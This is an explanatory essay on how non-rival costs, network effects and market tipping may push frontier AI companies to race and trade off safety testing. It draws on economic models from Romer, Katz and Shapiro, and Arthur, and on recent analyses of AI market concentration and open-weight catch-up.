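# Network effects, winner-take-all markets and the pressure to race in AI and other software

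## The argument from market structure to racing, and its terms

Software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, and some programs become more useful as more people use them. Markets with these two features often end with one company holding most of the customers, as happened in web search and in operating systems for office computers. Economists have modelled such markets since at least the 1980s. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used that work to explain why the companies building the most capable AI models develop them so quickly, and why the pressure to move quickly may lead them to test their models less.

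The explanation usually comes in compressed form. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, likens AI development to a "winner-take-all" contest in which the first developer to reach key capabilities collects a disproportionate reward, and derives from this an intense pressure to put speed ahead of safety testing. That account runs together four claims:

1. The economics of software favour concentration, so that one firm or a few end up with most of the market.
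2. The eventual winner's profit is large compared with the runner-up's.
3. Arriving early raises a firm's chance of becoming the winner.
4. Firms take part of the time they gain by arriving early from safety work, such as testing a model before release.

The argument fails if any one of these claims fails. If ten firms could serve the AI market side by side as cheaply as one, there would be no single prize to race for. A firm that expected to earn nearly as much in second place as in first would spend little to improve its odds of winning. If customers end up with the best product regardless of when it came out, a developer might do better to take another six months to improve quality. And a firm can arrive early by renting more chips or hiring more engineers, without cutting any tests. The claims also hold to different degrees, so a weak one may reduce the pressure to race without removing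 it.

Even if the argument from market structure to racing fails, AI companies could still be hurrying for reasons unrelated to market structure. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, collect statements by American politicians who cite competition with China as a reason for light regulation. That motive would exist even if no software market ever became concentrated.

### Forces for and against concentration

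A non-rival good is something that one person can use without leaving less of it for others. A spreadsheet program is non-rival because a million accountants can run the same code at once. Designs are also non-rival, as are the weights of a trained AI model, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, is close to zero for a download of the spreadsheet program. Another answer from an AI model costs somewhat more, since chips have to run and draw electricity each time, but still very little compared with training. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, cite a figure of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. For a given training cost, the firm with the most customers spends the least per customer.

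A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as others use it, or as other companies make complementary products for it. Messaging apps have a direct network effect because they are worth little to people whose friends don't use them. Phones have an indirect one because people want the phone that runs the most apps, and programmers write apps for the phone that most people own. Data-enabled learning is different: the product improves because its maker learns from users' data. A map service, for example, learns from drivers' phones which roads are jammed, so drivers benefit from each other's data without interacting. Writers on AI often call this a network effect too. Goldstein and Salib describe the version that worries some antitrust scholars, in which more users supply more training data, the data yield a better model, and the better model attracts more users.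 But they doubt that user data still matter much to progress in AI.

Either mechanism can lead to tipping, in which a small lead in users grows until one product holds most of the market. The economist Paul Belleflamme, in IPdigIT's *An introduction to the economics of platform competition* (2020), compares it to tossing a coin that becomes more biased towards heads each time it lands heads. When two messaging apps compete for the pupils of one school, the early lead is largely luck, but once the class groups have settled on one app, few newcomers pick the other.

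A market that tips completely becomes a winner-take-all market, in which one firm ends up with nearly all the profit. If a few rivals survive with small shares, "winner-take-most" is the better name, and Belleflamme reviews several forces that let competing platforms coexist in this way. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Beyond a 'Winner-Takes-All' Strategy for Platforms* cites social media and online auctions as markets where one platform captured most users, but notes that many competitors persist in other platform markets. Social media is a debatable example, since Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube exist alongside Facebook. Whether it counts as winner-take-all depends on how narrowly the market is defined.

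Switching costs are the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier, for example when moving ten years of photographs from one online storage service to another. High switching costs protect the firm that already has the customers. Multi-homing, using two or more competing products at the same time, weakens that protection, because a person with three messaging apps on one phone does not have to choose among them. Goldstein and Salib note that an industry with strong network effects can remain highly competitive if switching costs are low or multi-homing is easy.

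A large share of users also does not guarantee a large profit. A leader that has to keep cutting prices to hold its customers may win most of a market and earn little from it. Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues but very thin margins, which would make the claim about the winner's profit false.

### Concentration, early arrival and racing

People who speak of an AI race often mean that only a few firms will control the market, that the first to enter it will be among them, and that the firms are hurrying. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

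A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes from arriving early rather than from being better or cheaper. For example, an accounting program might sign up shops before any rival exists and keep them because moving the books is a chore. It may keep only those shops while newer programs divide the rest, so being early helped it even though the market never concentrated. By contrast, MySpace had a large social network before Facebook entered, but collapsed rapidly afterwards. Goldstein and Salib tell a similar story about AI. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist because it had just invented the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, but the younger companies OpenAI and Anthropic then overtook it. So a market can go to the best firm rather than the first. These two cases show only that an early lead can be lost, not how often that happens.

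Racing means developing or releasing faster than a firm would choose if its rivals had to keep to the same slower pace. A firm that works fast only because its customers are waiting is not racing. Firms can race without the market becoming concentrated. For example, two makers of photo-editing apps might each release a half-tested feature in November because the other would otherwise get the Christmas customers, and in January each might still have about half the market. A market can also be concentrated without racing, since a monopolist with locked-in customers has no rivals to race. Looser definitions are common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes developers or states that compete by rapidly developing and deploying AI for strategic or economic advantage, without comparing their speed to how fast they would have gone otherwise.

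More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, a report on the company's plan to sell shares to the public. A company that depends this heavily on new models can lose sales within months of falling behind, whether or not anyone ever wins the market for good. AI companies may already resemble the makers of photo apps in this respect.

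Economists make a related distinction between competition for a market and competition within it. Firms compete for a market when they expect one of them to end up with nearly all of it. They give products away and accept losses to sign up users, because only the winner will later be able to raise prices without losing many users to rivals. Firms that compete within a market share its customers, and regularly gain or lose some of them on price and quality. *Two-sided Markets, Pricing, and Network Effects* (Jullien, Pavan and Rysman, 2021) treats the two cases separately, and under competition for the market it discusses pricing strategies that can keep entrants out. Which kind of competition occurs depends largely on interoperability, the ability of one firm's product to work with another's, which Belleflamme calls a critical game-changer. Email providers compete within a market because a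 customer of one can write to a customer of any other. Companies whose messaging apps do not connect with one another have more reason to compete for the whole market.

The chain of four claims describes competition for a market, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether AI companies are competing this way. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of a flagship model by 80%, TechCentral.ie reports. A company hoping to dominate the market later would make such a cut to gain users, but so would a company with no such hope that had to match cheaper rivals.

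### The companies and how they sell AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as frontier developers. These companies sell their models in three main ways. Consumers use an assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, through an app or a website, either free or for a fixed monthly fee. Software developers pay for metered access so that their own programs can send requests to a model. They pay by the token, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes as a small unit of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. Companies buy licences for their staff, and also agents, which are programs that carry out office or coding tasks in many steps. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* lists Claude Cowork as Anthropic's agent for businesses. These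 categories overlap, because large companies also pay by the token. Anthropic expects payment by use to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue", according to its October 2026 prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Customers can instead use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Meta in the United States have released such models.

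These differences affect several steps in the argument. A person who chats with a free assistant can try another the same evening, while a bank that has built its claims handling around one model may need months of retesting to switch. An open-weight model of similar quality limits what any market leader can charge either of them.

### Pacing, shared hazard and the cost to safety

Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up. A browser maker paces if it holds back new features until its security team has finished with the old ones. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) records that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. A company can want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. Mowshowitz (2026),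 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants the rest of the programme to apply across the industry. On this reading, Anthropic would choose a slower pace if its rivals had to keep to it too, and it meets the definition of racing as long as they do not.

A shared hazard is a risk created by one developer whose harm falls on all developers and on the public. Ordinary software has mild versions. For example, if a company sells home cameras with a security flaw, criminals can take over the cameras and use them to knock other companies' websites offline. Writers on AI are concerned about a far larger hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) sets out a model in which a catastrophe at any one developer destroys what every developer stood to gain. Each developer still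 has a reason to hurry, because it keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier and counts only its own part of the danger that its speed adds. Shared hazard therefore strengthens the case for a common pace but does not give any single firm enough reason to adopt one.

The trade-off between speed and safety is easiest to see with chips. A developer uses the same computing capacity to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so capacity used for one is unavailable for the others. Release timing involves a similar choice, because delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, as TechCentral.ie reports, that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. Companies about to sell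 shares routinely list many risks, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out, so the admission is evidence that Anthropic sees a trade-off but does not show how large it is.

A company that expects the first arrival to take the whole market will hurry just as much if it is wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the important factor in competition among AI companies is key decision-makers' apparent belief in the advantage of being first, which drives up research spending. OpenAI expressed a related worry in its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that the late stages of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Arbel and Tokson, writing about the rivalry between the United States and China, go further and suggest that talk of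 a race may bring one about, since each side treats the other's investment as proof of a race.

Competition does not affect all safety work equally. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that fierce competition will induce considerable investment against many types of accident, but that companies will neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks. A company whose assistant deletes customers' files will lose those customers. But research on a disaster that has not yet happened brings in no immediate sales, and a company in a hurry can postpone it without customers noticing.

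## Costly to create, cheap to copy: non-rival goods and concentration

The argument that software markets concentrate starts with costs. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) gives the standard account of non-rival goods. It distinguishes rivalry from excludability, which is an owner's ability to keep others from using a good. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on law. Computer code is non-rival, but copyright or encryption can make it excludable. Romer contrasts designs with the ability to add, which is rival. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, while a photocopier can duplicate a design for almost nothing.

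His main example is a disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 drives, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage from twice the inputs, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

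Romer writes output as F(A, X), where A is non-rival inputs such as designs and X is rival inputs such as factories and workers. Multiplying the rival inputs by a number λ multiplies output by the same number, so F(A, λX) = λF(A, X). If better designs also raise output, multiplying both kinds of input by a λ greater than one multiplies output by more than λ, so F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

Such a firm therefore cannot survive by selling at marginal cost. If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, revenue would cover the wages and the interest on the factory but leave nothing for the engineering. The firm has to charge more than that, so it needs some power over its price. Many firms can have this power at once. In Romer's model, each firm sells a different good for more than it costs to produce, and new firms can enter freely, so over its lifetime a design earns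 back only what it cost. Whether one firm takes the whole market depends on the size of the development cost relative to the market and on how readily customers accept one product in place of another.

### Cost per customer

In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian points out that information normally has a fixed cost of production and no further costs. Textbooks often assume this cost structure, but Varian notes that it rarely describes physical goods, because nearly every production process reaches a capacity limit. Computer chips come close, since a plant costs several billion dollars and one more chip costs a few dollars. In the 1998 lecture slides *The Information Economy*, Varian adds that the fixed costs of information are also sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover them if the product fails. The maker of a failed word processor cannot sell its code the way a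 bankrupt airline can sell its planes.

Varian and Carl Shapiro applied these ideas to business strategy in *Information Rules* (1998). *Information Economy*, a textbook chapter on that book, compares a newspaper, whose first copy costs far more to produce than any later one, with a sandwich, which costs about the same to make however many the shop makes.

Suppose a program costs $1 billion to develop and $2 to serve to each customer. A firm with 10 million customers then has an average cost of $102 per customer, and a firm with 100 million has an average cost of $12. If the serving cost is instead $60, to represent the computing that AI answers require, the averages are $160 and $70.

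| Serving cost per customer | Average cost, 10 million customers | Average cost, 100 million customers | Smaller firm's cost as a multiple of the larger firm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $102 | $12 | 8.5 |
| $60 | $160 | $70 | 2.3 |

The smaller firm's disadvantage is $90 per customer in both rows. But if it has to charge $102 for something its rival can sell for $12, it will lose nearly all its customers, while at $160 against $70 it may keep the ones who like its product better.

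Real AI companies seem closer to the second row. Goldstein and Salib cite speculation that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, cost about $1 billion to train, and they put the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion. Serving would then be five-sixths of the total, close to the $60 out of $70 in the example. These figures are rough. The serving estimate draws on a 2024 news report, while the user count beside it, more than 900 million, dates from February 2026. Korinek and Vipra (2024) also note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that estimates of training cost usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. If the fixed cost includes those runs and the rest of a company's research, large firms have a bigger advantage than the second row suggests.

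AI companies also face capacity limits, which Varian thought information goods did not have. A software company can sell a million more downloads overnight, but an AI company needs more chips to serve a million more heavy users. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. While that lasts, even a firm with the best model at the lowest price cannot take all of its rivals' customers.

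Cheap copying can also turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in income, as Sherwin Rosen argued about performers in his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*. A concert hall limits a pianist's audience, but a recording can reach every listener, so the best pianist can sell to most of the market while one who is nearly as good sells very little. The effect is weaker if customers will accept a slightly worse product at a lower price. In September 2024 the leading AI models were close substitutes. Korinek and Vipra calculate from a public ranking, in which users choose the better of two answers, that the top model would beat the fifth-ranked one only 57% of the time.

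### Development costs that grow with the market

The example assumed that development cost $1 billion regardless of the number of customers. But the economist John Sutton argued that in many industries firms choose how much to sink into a product, and spend more when there are more customers to win. He called this spending endogenous sunk costs. His early work dealt with advertising by European food companies, and *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) extended the approach to research and development, as *Technological concentrations*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, explains.

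Suppose customers in some industry pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and a competitive product costs $1 billion a year to develop. The industry has room for ten firms at most. If the market grows tenfold and development still costs $1 billion, it has room for a hundred. But if each firm responds by spending $10 billion a year on a better product, it still has room for only ten. Sutton concluded that markets where firms compete through advertising or research can stay concentrated however large they become.

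He measured the strength of this effect with a number he called alpha. Vahaly, another reviewer, describes alpha as a newcomer's profitability relative to what existing firms spend on research. When alpha is high, a firm can gain a lot by outspending everyone else, and few firms can keep up. For AI, the evidence on alpha is mixed. A model's performance rises slowly with the computing power used to train it, so outspending a rival yields only a modestly better model. Yet Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, which suggests many customers will pay for a modest improvement.

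Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. They put the computing cost of Gemini Ultra, Google's leading model of 2023, at $130 million. Extrapolating the growth in spending gives a training cost of nearly $4 billion for a frontier model in 2026. As spending rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which Korinek and Vipra describe as a growing force towards natural monopoly. They connect it with the fate of several smaller companies in 2024, including the start-up Inflection AI. In March, Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the cost of competing or the expected profits will grow faster.

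### How followers catch up

Non-rivalry also works against the leader, because a rival can use a method without depriving its inventor of it. AI companies can only partly keep rivals from using their methods. Staff take methods to new employers, and Korinek and Vipra observe that entrants often have to pay a premium to hire people away from the market leaders. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three of the same public ranking within 17 months. Narayanan and Kapur add in their newsletter essay *Up the Stack* that the leading developers have adopted each major advance in training at nearly the same time.

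Rivals can also imitate a strong model through distillation, which means asking it many questions and training their own model on its answers. A company that sells its model's answers is therefore also selling potential training material. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an April 2026 essay on whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete with the frontier this way.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its power to exclude others, because other companies can then sell the model's answers without having paid to train it. Epoch AI has tested, for example, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot running on Fireworks' servers and one by Zhipu running on Together's. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta published its Llama models partly for commercial reasons. It made its money from advertising and had entered the market late, so it lost little by giving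 away a model that was then behind the frontier. Meta kept some control through its licence, which excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months and 7 points, so open models were still close behind, but the gap had grown slightly.

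Other measurements suggest four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On an Epoch AI test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. The estimate also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but that closed model was no longer the best. On the index used for the comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the leading closed model 60.

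Customers may not switch to an open model even if it scores about as well as a closed one on tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the DeepSeek model that drew wide attention in January 2025. But they think two of the newest open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. If they are right, open models became serious competitors for this work only in the summer of 2026.

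Matching a leading AI model also costs much less than building it. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was trained with about one-eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better training methods halve the cost of training every eight months, which would explain a saving of less than half over that period. Imitation may account for some of the remaining difference, and so may error in the data, since Epoch AI marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

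At that rate of halving, the $1 billion program in the example would cost a follower $125 million two years later. With 12.5 million customers, the follower would spend $10 per customer on development, the same as the leader spent with 100 million. The follower's product would be two years out of date, so it would suit only customers who do not need the latest one.

Prices have fallen quickly too. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in the 18 months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its models also improved over that time, so the price of text of GPT-4's original quality fell at least as far. Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's o3 model, at $10 per million input tokens, with the more capable GPT-5, at $1.25. They say this drop took about eight months, but according to Epoch AI's records, o3 was released in April 2025, so it took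 about four.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q. Both versions of the earlier example meet this definition. If serving each customer costs $2, one firm can serve 100 million customers for $1.2 billion, while two firms that split them need $2.2 billion, or 83% more. If it costs $60, the totals are $7 billion and $8 billion, so the second firm raises the total cost by only 14%.

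Korinek and Vipra stress economies of scope as well as scale. A developer that has paid for one general model can adapt it to copy-editing, travel planning, programming or health advice for far less than the model cost. A specialist would have to recover the whole cost of a comparable model from a single field. They also recall that many firms started digital platforms in the early 2000s, most lost money for years, and a few survivors then earned monopoly profits. They present the possibility that AI will follow the same path as a risk, not a forecast, and their own evidence shows that the market can change quickly. Their first draft, in September 2023, described GPT-4 as having a large technological lead. A year later, 14 companies had produced models that outscored the original GPT-4.

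Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, because what matters is the size of the fixed cost relative to demand. If $1 billion of training and $5 billion of serving bring in more than $10 billion of revenue, the training cost will not keep a well-financed rival out. They add that models improve only slowly as training grows, so a newcomer can offer something nearly as good for much less money. If the cost of laying railway track in the nineteenth century had halved every eight months, they argue, a second line would still have been wasteful, but within a few years the waste would have been trivial. Product differences also help small firms, since some customers prefer Claude's manner or its code to ChatGPT's and may pay for both.

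Goldstein and Salib make a good case that several companies will supply capable models, but a weaker one that several will supply models at the frontier. They compare the cost of training GPT-5 with OpenAI's revenue at about the same time. On Sutton's account, companies will spend more on training as revenue grows, so the comparison could look much worse for newcomers a few years later. Goldstein and Salib also discuss cheap imitation, but only of models that are some months old. Both sides may therefore be right, with a handful of companies able to pay to train the newest models and many able to supply slightly older ones.

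Goldstein and Salib accept a similar picture and see an advantage in it. A frontier company may earn unusually high profits on a new model until its followers catch up, and must then produce a better one to earn them again. The reward for hurrying is therefore a few months of higher prices with each release.

### Selling answers at cost

Narayanan and Kapur also doubt that any company will monopolise the supply of models, but they are more pessimistic about profits. They start from the Bertrand paradox in economics. If two firms sell the same product and customers buy from whichever is cheaper, each firm gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches marginal cost. Narayanan and Kapur think that inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, fits these conditions unusually well. The leading models perform alike and cost similar amounts to train, any supplier can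 serve customers anywhere, and software developers can easily switch suppliers. Collusion is unlikely because cheaper models are nearly as good as the leading ones. If the price did fall to marginal cost, model developers, like Romer's disk-drive firm, would have nothing left to pay for the design.

They find similar outcomes in older industries with high fixed costs. Telecom companies expanded network capacity so fast in the late 1990s that prices crashed and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as profit. Sellers of business software, by contrast, have had gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar disputes part of the history and attributes the thin profits of railways, electricity and telecom companies mainly to regulation.

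Narayanan and Kapur calculate that at a net margin of 5%, AI companies would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion to recoup $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years. This overstates the difficulty, because companies normally deduct the wear on their equipment when calculating net profit. Profits could also be large at thin margins. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with revenue of $10 trillion and a margin of 1%, which would give each a profit of $100 billion.

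The shortage of computing capacity currently holds prices up. Bertrand's result assumes that either firm could serve every customer, and an AI company that has run out of chips gains nothing by undercutting a rival. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarcity to sustain high margins, but they think new data centres and more efficient models will end the shortage. They also disagree with Goldstein and Salib about how much AI models differ. If customers care about the differences that Goldstein and Salib describe, several companies can charge more than marginal cost, as the firms in Romer's model do.

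Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to seek profit from products built on top of their models, such as coding tools and office agents, which customers find harder to replace than the models themselves. OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT and less from metered access to its models. In Narayanan and Kapur's view, a company whose model is briefly ahead gains little lasting advantage unless the customers it attracts stay for the product.

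## Network effects and learning from users: how a market tips

An AI company that is briefly ahead has a better chance of keeping its new customers if the product improves for each of them as others join. Network effects and data-enabled learning can both cause this. Web search and social media each relied on at least one of these mechanisms, and much of the worry about an AI monopoly comes from the belief that AI has them too.

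### Expectations can pick the winner

People who buy a product with a network effect often have to guess how many others will buy it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built a model around this guess. A person whose basic willingness to pay is r will pay r + v(yᵉ), where yᵉ is the expected number of users and v is the extra value of a network of that size. The extra value rises with the number of users, but more and more slowly. The firms then choose how much to sell, and the result counts as an equilibrium only if the expectations turn out to be correct.

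The same products and costs can lead to several equilibria. Suppose two companies sell identical messaging programs that cannot exchange messages with each other, and serving a customer costs nothing. Nobody would pay more than $10 for a program without other users, and every dollar off the price brings in another million buyers. A network of eight million users or more adds $14 to what each person will pay. If people expect the two programs to do equally well, each company sells to eight million customers at $8. If people expect everyone to choose the first program, its maker sells to 12 million customers at $12, and the second company would have to pay people more than $2 each to take its program.

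| What people expect | Customers | Price | First company's profit | Second company's profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even split | 8 million each | $8 | $64 million | $64 million | $128 million |
| The first program wins | 12 million and none | $12 | $144 million | $0 | $72 million |

If the programs could exchange messages, both would belong to one network. Katz and Shapiro prove that full compatibility leaves only one equilibrium, in which the firms have equal shares. In the example, a company that people expect to win would lose $80 million by agreeing to compatibility, while its rival would gain $64 million and customers $56 million. This matches Katz and Shapiro's general finding that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. Firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to want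 it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

Incompatibility also widens the gap between winning and losing. If the programs are compatible, each company earns $64 million. If they are not, one earns $144 million and the other nothing, so each has good reason to spend heavily on looking like the winner. Katz and Shapiro do not explain how people form their expectations, and their model covers only a single period, so it cannot show how a lead develops.

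### How a small lead grows

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models customers who arrive one after another and can see what earlier customers chose. Its simplest example is an island where cars have just been introduced and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to choose the same side, everyone else joins them.

His main model has two products, A and B, and two equally common types of user, R and S. Suppose an R-type values A at 10 plus the number of people already using A, and B at 6 plus the number already using B. For an S-type, the 10 and the 6 are swapped. Users arrive in random order, choose one product and never switch.

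At first each type picks its favourite. But an S-type compares 6 plus A's users with 10 plus B's users, and prefers A once A is ahead by five. From then on both types choose A, and every new user adds to its lead. In general, an S-type switches when A's lead exceeds (b − a)/s, where b − a is how much the S-type initially prefers B and s is the value that each existing user adds. A market therefore tips sooner when preferences are weak or the network effect is strong.

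Before that point, each arrival raises or lowers the lead by one, like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. A's chance of taking the market can therefore be calculated, assuming that an S-type who sees no difference between A and B stays with B.

| Users of A | Users of B | Value of A to an S-type | Value of B to an S-type | A's chance of taking the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 50% |
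| 10 | 8 | 16 | 18 | 70% |
| 12 | 8 | 18 | 18 | 90% |
| 13 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 100% |

If the two products start level, the market tips after 25 arrivals on average. Someone who knew every user's tastes could predict that one product would win, but not which one, because that depends on small events such as which type of user happens to arrive early. After the market has tipped, it becomes harder and harder for the losing product to come back. With 113 users for A and 8 for B, an S-type user would get a benefit of 119 from A and 18 from B, so B's maker would have to offer that user more than 101 to choose B.

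The timing of a sale matters a lot in this model. When the race starts level, one extra user raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but once A is five users ahead, another user makes no difference to the outcome. A company that thinks it is in such a market will pay far more for customers now than for the same customers next year.

Four leading journals rejected W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) over six years before the Economic Journal published it, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. By the 1990s Silicon Valley had embraced the paper's idea that increasing returns can lock a market into one technology, and many technology companies have come to believe something similar.

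### What keeps a market from tipping

Strong and varied tastes delay tipping. If each type of user preferred its favourite by 40 points instead of 4, the market would tip only when one product led by 41 users, and the average wait would grow from 25 arrivals to 1,681. A market with a few hundred customers would usually stay divided. Arthur mentions cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine shared the market until the 1920s. The ring-frame was more efficient, but the mule could spin a wider range of cotton grades, so the better machine for a mill depended on the cotton it could get.

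A network effect can also stop growing as more people join. If other users never added more than 3 points of value, an S-type would get at most 9 from A and at least 10 from B, and would keep choosing B however many people used A. Many network effects probably weaken in this way, since most people want to reach their friends and colleagues and care much less about reaching another million strangers.

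Compatibility removes the incentive to pick the product with more users. If the users of A and B can all deal with one another, both products offer the same network, and people choose between them on taste alone. Katz and Shapiro contrast ordinary stereos, which could play records from any company, with quadraphonic players, which needed records made for their own system. Multi-homing, or using both products, has a similar effect, because each person who does it adds one user to each product and leaves the leader's lead unchanged.

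Extra users can make a product worse or more expensive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the best dam sites fill up. Customers in such a market tend to move to whichever product has fewer users, so market shares stay close together. AI services may have this problem to some extent while chips are scarce, because a company with too many users for its computers has to slow its answers or limit how much each person can ask.

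AI assistants also seem to have little direct network effect. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contested Ground* that most generative AI tools serve individuals and do not connect users. A student who revises chemistry with Claude gains nothing when a classmate signs up. Shared workspaces could be an exception, since an assistant that edits a team's documents is more useful if the whole team has it. That might lead a company to settle on one assistant, but it would give other companies no reason to choose the same one.

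### The dispute over lock-in

Arthur also argued that a market can tip towards the worse product. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces his example. Product A is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Product B is worth only 4 at first, but its value rises by 3 with every ten adoptions. The first user picks A, which makes A slightly better for later users, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next user, while B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

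The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that offices used. David thought this shut out the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which he believed was much better.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the history and the theory. Puffert describes how they traced the claims for Dvorak to dubious experiments and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* argues that customers in Arthur's example can choose B from the start if they know that it will attract many users and be better once it has them. If they don't know this, an owner of B can pay early users to choose it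 and recover the money from later ones. On the figures above, 100 users would get a total value of 1,450 from A and 1,750 from B, so B's owner could afford larger subsidies than A's.

For the worse product to win, someone would therefore have to know enough to see the mistake and yet fail to profit from correcting it, which Liebowitz and Margolis consider unlikely. They distinguish such avoidable mistakes from two common situations that they regard as consistent with standard economics. An early choice may persist without being worse than the alternative, or it may look wrong later because of something nobody could have known at the time.

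They support their case with the history of video recorders. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling a machine that used the rival VHS format, for $1,000. It could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax and enough for a whole football game. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines under its own name, cut its price to $996, but within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Sony's lead in users had not protected it from a product with a longer recording time.

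Puffert replies that people often do not know the payoffs in advance, so a market can settle on one product before anyone learns that another would have been better. He also observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's claim about the typing schools. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David denies that his theory depends on market failure and argues that history can shape an outcome without making it inefficient. Still, there is little evidence that markets get stuck with bad products. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who reported few examples in real markets or in the laboratory.

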